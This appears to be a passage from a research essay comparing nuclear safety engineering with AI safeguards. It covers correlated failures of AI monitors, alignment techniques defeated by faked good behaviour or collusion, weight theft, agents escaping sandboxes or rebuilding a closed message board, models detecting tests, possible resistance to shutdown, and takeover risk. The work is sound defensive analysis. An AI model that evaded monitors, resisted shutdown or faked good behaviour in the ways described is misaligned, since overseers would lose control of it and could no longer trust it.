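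Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, come closer to arguing that the nuclear approach carries over to AI. They recommend more than 100 strategies from nuclear and other engineering that don't require a list of possible events or their frequencies, including safety margins, physical separation, layered defences and fail-safe designs. In an earlier study, reviewers considered these strategies for a working AI system that sometimes made things up, and judged 15 percent of them highly promising and new to the project. This is encouraging, but it reflects the reviewers' opinions and doesn't show that the system made fewer errors.

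The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists redundant defences and safety buffers among the tools that AI developers might take from nuclear safety and biosafety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Kapoor objected to the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, none of which apply to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that civilian power is a different case. This is only partly convincing, because power plants also have clear physical constraints and discrete accidents, and FLEX works largely because of them.

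Ee and colleagues take independence, diversity and redundancy from nuclear safety but advise against copying its specific measures. They think computer security is a better model because its systems change quickly and its defenders face deliberate attackers. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the fields differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but a developer can rely on something like FLEX only if AI resembles a reactor in the five respects above.

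### Counterparts to cooling and containment

Nearly all the danger in a reactor is in the fuel. Ee and colleagues note that serious accidents tend to follow a standard course in which the core melts and radioactive material then spreads. Protecting cooling and containment therefore helps against a wide range of causes. An AI model has no comparable single source of danger. It could give a patient bad advice, help a criminal or break into a server. Mengesha (2026), who also draws on nuclear safety in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, concedes that AI harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, a cyberattack might compromise safety at a biology laboratory, and psychological harm might build up slowly among vulnerable users.

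Limiting what a model can reach is a reasonable counterpart to containment. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 had different causes, but reliably blocking internet access would have prevented all of them.

The flattering GPT-4o update didn't cross such a boundary, because the harm was in ordinary answers to users. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that engineers find this kind of failure hard to guard against because software doesn't wear out or break like a pump. It usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, so a barrier designed to respond to a breakdown may never act.

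Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control. They should set limits the system must never exceed, such as a maximum pressure, and give its controllers, human or automated, the information and power to enforce them. She considers this better than stacking barriers against component failures. But a rule that no test may open an outside connection applies whatever causes the attempt, just as FLEX applies whatever causes the emergency. Her criticism is therefore a stronger argument against copying the nuclear industry's layers of hardware than against protecting functions.

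Setting such limits is easier for physical machines. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, stays within a set of safe operating states. If a measurement such as temperature or magnet current approaches its limit, protection systems can remove the beam or cut the power. Even there, an electrical fault in 2008 released helium much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis. AI developers can count network connections or payments, but nobody can measure how close a conversation is to harming someone.

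For AI, the nearest counterpart to cooling a reactor is continuing the work that depended on the model. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, the scheduling has to continue after the model stops, much as a reactor's cooling has to continue after the chain reaction stops. The model itself needs nothing further to keep it safe once it has stopped running.

AI developers can therefore identify some functions worth protecting whatever goes wrong: limiting what a model can reach, monitoring what it does, being able to stop it, controlling copies of it, and keeping essential services running. Protecting these functions helps with many failures of agents that act on computer systems, but much less with harmful answers that a model is allowed to give.

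### What alignment techniques have in common

FLEX is useful only if the event leaves some equipment, water and connections intact. For AI, the question is whether the same thing that makes a model dangerous would also defeat the safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked this about alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

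They took seven techniques and seven conditions, and judged for each of the 49 pairs whether the condition would give the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They based these judgments on published research and ran no experiments.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers now train models. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Training from AI feedback replaces some of those people with another model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which developers hope will outperform the supervisor.

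The other four are further from current practice or work differently:

- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.
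- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

These are the totals from Dung and Mai's table:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way | 6 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, with 1 unclear |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | 4 |
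| Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, spreads to other behaviour | 4 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3, with 1 unclear |
| Developers can't or won't bear the technique's cost | 2, with 1 unclear |

Their text is slightly more pessimistic, because it also describes iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion.

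The three techniques that fit current training share five of the seven weaknesses. Training from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six. A developer who used all three might count three layers of protection, but dangerous generalisation alone could defeat them all. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they would probably be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that companies would avoid them. Debate and representation engineering are the best pair, because only dangerous generalisation could defeat both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate.

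The study gives good reason not to count training methods as separate layers, but it can't show how often they would fail together, because two techniques could share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and controls on deployed systems, which resemble portable pumps much more closely than training methods do, though they consider these measures promising because they differ so much from training methods. Two techniques that appear to have no weakness in common could still share one that nobody has thought of, since the analysis starts from seven listed conditions.

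### Two safeguards and a shared cause

Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a hundred, but even a small overlap in what causes them to fail can remove most of the benefit of the second safeguard.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a shared cause, such as a compromised server that both rely on, disables them together. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so in the other 95 percent of cases each must fail for its own reasons about 5.3 percent of the time. The chance that both fail is:

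0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

That is about one time in 19, or five times as often as before. The table compares some ways to improve on it:

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1% |
| Two, with a shared cause in 5% of cases | 5.3% |
| Three, with the same shared cause | 5.0% |
| Two, with the shared cause reduced to 2.5% of cases | 2.8% |

A third safeguard hardly helps if the same cause that disables the first two disables it too. Moving the monitor to a separate server would help more than adding another monitor.

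In the NRC's experience, a fault at a plant is often significant in substantial part because it raises the potential for common-cause failure. Leveson (2020) notes in *Safety III* that very low calculated accident rates depend on assuming that the initial disturbance, the failure of the protection system and the failure of the barriers are independent, because each works on different physical principles. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may have much more in common than a steel vessel and a diesel pump do.

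Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with models that judge whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, together they would have missed 1.1 percent, but they missed 5.2 percent, close to the result in the invented example. A set of fixed rules combined with one AI judge missed only 1.3 percent, because the rules were a different kind of safeguard and made different mistakes. But the rules did much worse on kinds of action they had not been written for, which limits their value against an unknown failure.

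*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment from long before modern AI, in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as capability rises. A developer who replaces an old monitor with a more capable one may catch more problems overall but lose some of the independence that made the monitor useful as a second layer.

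### Earthquakes do not respond to defences

Unlike earthquakes, people who misuse AI look for the weakest safeguard and try a different approach if it holds. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts, each different enough to count as a separate case. If two independent safeguards fail together 1 percent of the time, the attacker has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With the shared cause, the chance is 93 percent. An attacker who finds out what the shared cause is may need only one attempt.

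Unlike the water at Fukushima Daiichi, AI systems can also adapt without an attacker directing them. After OpenAI closed a message board that its agents had improvised, other agents rebuilt it using folder names.

Gutfraind and Bier reply that security engineers have long dealt with adaptive opponents. They suggest using methods such as secrecy, deception, random checks and gaps between users and sensitive data against both AI systems and human attackers. These methods help, but they mostly make success harder or more expensive for the attacker. Removing an ability altogether, such as by denying a model any payment tool, is a stronger measure than trying to recognise bad intent, although somebody might still persuade an employee to connect the tool.

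An AI safeguard therefore has a fair chance of surviving an unknown failure if it works differently from the other safeguards and the model can't alter it. That chance is much lower when someone can keep testing the safeguard and learn from each attempt.

### Time to notice and act

A reactor crew that loses power can calculate how long the batteries and water will last, but an AI developer has no comparable way to estimate how much time it has to respond to a failure. An agent might do damage in a minute, or a faulty model might give slightly bad advice for a year before anyone notices. Mengesha accepts that AI may leave less time to respond than nuclear accidents or epidemics do, and that institutions can't safely learn by going through repeated disasters. Gutfraind and Bier recommend measures to detect and respond to problems where there is enough time to intervene.

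The record so far suggests that people can have time to prevent an AI failure, even though computers act quickly. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning before the break-in at Hugging Face, and better rules for responding to alerts could have helped them use that time.

Developers can also build in extra time to respond, much as a reactor crew makes batteries last longer by switching off equipment. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying takes about 56 hours. The limit works whether the thief is a spy, an employee or the model itself, as long as the thief can't raise the limit, compress the file or carry it out on a disk. It also gives monitoring staff more than two days to notice the copying, if they are watching.

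Mengesha also suggests saving time on the decision. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. The register would be another list that missed some failures. But a cloud provider that had already agreed on who could order it to disconnect a customer's computers could use that arrangement in failures with many different causes.

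An AI model can finish some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, before anyone reads the alert. A useful safeguard against these actions has to block them in advance or limit how much damage one of them can do.

### Stopping a model that has no decay heat

Leveson's *Safety III* describes reliance on barriers and a "safe state" as particular to nuclear power. Aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. Ee and colleagues give this as one reason not to copy the nuclear approach to safety in AI.

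The objection is overstated for a model running on its developer's own computers. In one respect such a model is safer to stop than a reactor, because it has no decay heat. The crews at Fukushima Daini needed more than two days to cool reactors that had already shut down. Once a developer has stopped every copy of a model and any programs it started, the model can't do anything else.

The difficulty is finding every copy of a model. Citing work by Sastry and colleagues on controlling computer hardware, Hatz notes that the spread of released model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Stolen weights can be copied many times, unlike nuclear fuel that leaves a plant. Mengesha describes an intermediate case in which a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. The developer would not know whether the danger was over, and company frameworks don't set out a clear response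 to this.

Stopping a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, such as an injury to someone who followed its advice. The same is true of a reactor that has released radioactive material, so nuclear engineers put most of their effort into acting before a release.

Dependence on AI also raises the cost of pausing it. Suppose that one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and that pausing a service for an hour while staff investigate costs $10 million. The pause is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $1 billion of harm when the alarm is genuine. If users can switch to an older model and the pause costs only $1 million, that threshold falls to $100 million. A good fallback therefore keeps users served during a pause and makes people more willing to order one.

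The change from one state to another can be dangerous too. Sakharov emphasises that an accelerator must pass safely between states as well as reach a good final one. A model that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. An automatic stop can do harm, as the fail-safe valves did at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, so somebody needs to check what depends on the model running before a developer makes "off" the automatic response.

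Finally, a future model might resist being turned off. A stop that relies on the model's cooperation would then be useless, so the controls need to be where the model can't change them. Dung and Mai consider it unclear whether current training methods will produce such resistance, and suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve in case they do.

### Tests and unfamiliar failures

Developers can test AI safeguards far more often than plant owners can test portable pumps. They can rerun an old incident thousands of times, restore the system after each run and change one detail at a time. They can also order a real shutdown, which delays work but damages nothing.

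But a pump behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, while AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Ee and colleagues add that failure rates are harder to estimate for software than for hardware, because hardware failures follow fairly regular patterns while software failures come from the design of the whole system. If a monitor catches 3,000 staged thefts in a row, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand thefts of that kind, but learns almost nothing about whether it would catch a theft unlike any in the test.

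Yang found another problem with testing safeguards one at a time. An addition to the fixed rules improved their score when he tested them alone, but it caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed. A developer who looked only at the rules' score would have thought the whole system had become safer. Developers need to test the safeguards together and give testers the freedom to look for a way past all of them.

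Tests of containment and stopping are more informative about unknown failures than tests of detection are. If engineers try every way they can find to send data out of a sandbox and none works, the result is useful regardless of why a model might later try. But the test is incomplete, because a more capable model might find a route the engineers missed, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Irreversible harm and the case for a halt

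Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that any plan for coping after a failure misses the main danger. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if a developer built it with anything like current techniques. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, they hold this view because they think nobody knows how to make such a system share human interests. They want an international halt to developing such AI.

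If they are right about what would happen, the argument for applying the nuclear approach to AI fails almost completely in that case. People would have no time to respond and no safe state to return to, and a developer could not test the safeguards on such a system without risking that outcome. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers the case for disaster unsettled, which is a reasonable answer to their near-certainty. But a developer who thinks the chance of such an outcome is 5 percent still has no equivalent of a nuclear plant's portable pumps for coping with it.

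Mengesha wants much more preparation for failures but accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risks. Nuclear regulators make a similar distinction. They expect the practical elimination of accidents that would release too much radioactive material, or release it too quickly, for emergency measures to work.

A developer who copied nuclear practice consistently would have to show that an irreversible AI disaster was impossible or extremely unlikely before building the system. Nobody can currently show that for a system far more capable than people, so nuclear practice supports delaying such a system more than building it with good emergency plans. Supporters of faster development can reply that delay also does harm, for example by making medical treatments arrive later, and that a halt in one country might only let another take the lead. Both are serious objections to a halt,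 but neither would make emergency plans effective against an irreversible disaster.

### Where the argument holds

The argument works best where the developer still controls the system and can reverse most of the harm:

| Kind of failure | Do safeguards work without knowing the cause? | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a service the developer runs | Usually | Somebody to notice, and a good earlier version |
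| Agent that exceeds its limits on the developer's computers | Often | Barriers of different kinds that the agent can't change, and automatic stops |
| Misuse by people who can keep trying | Partly | Limits on what the model can do, beyond filters that judge requests |
| Fault in a model that essential services rely on | Only with a fallback | A replacement that doesn't share the fault |
| Stolen weights | Before the theft, but hardly afterwards | Strong security and slow outgoing connections |
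| Irreversible disaster | Only by preventing it | Proof that it can't happen, or a decision not to build the system |

The first two rows cover most of the serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026. This may make the nuclear approach look better than it is, because those are the failures that companies can find, stop and describe. A model that gave subtly bad advice to millions of people would also belong in the first row, because its developer could withdraw it in a day. But nothing would alert the developer, who might not withdraw it for years.

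Essential services are where the nuclear approach could add most to what AI companies already do. When an AI system fails, an older model from the same developer is a convenient fallback, but it may have learned the same mistake. A model from another company is probably better, and trained staff with a paper procedure are better still for the few tasks that can't wait. A hospital that plans to find replacement staff only after its AI system stops would lack a ready backup like Zaporizhzhia's spare diesel generators, which were already connected.
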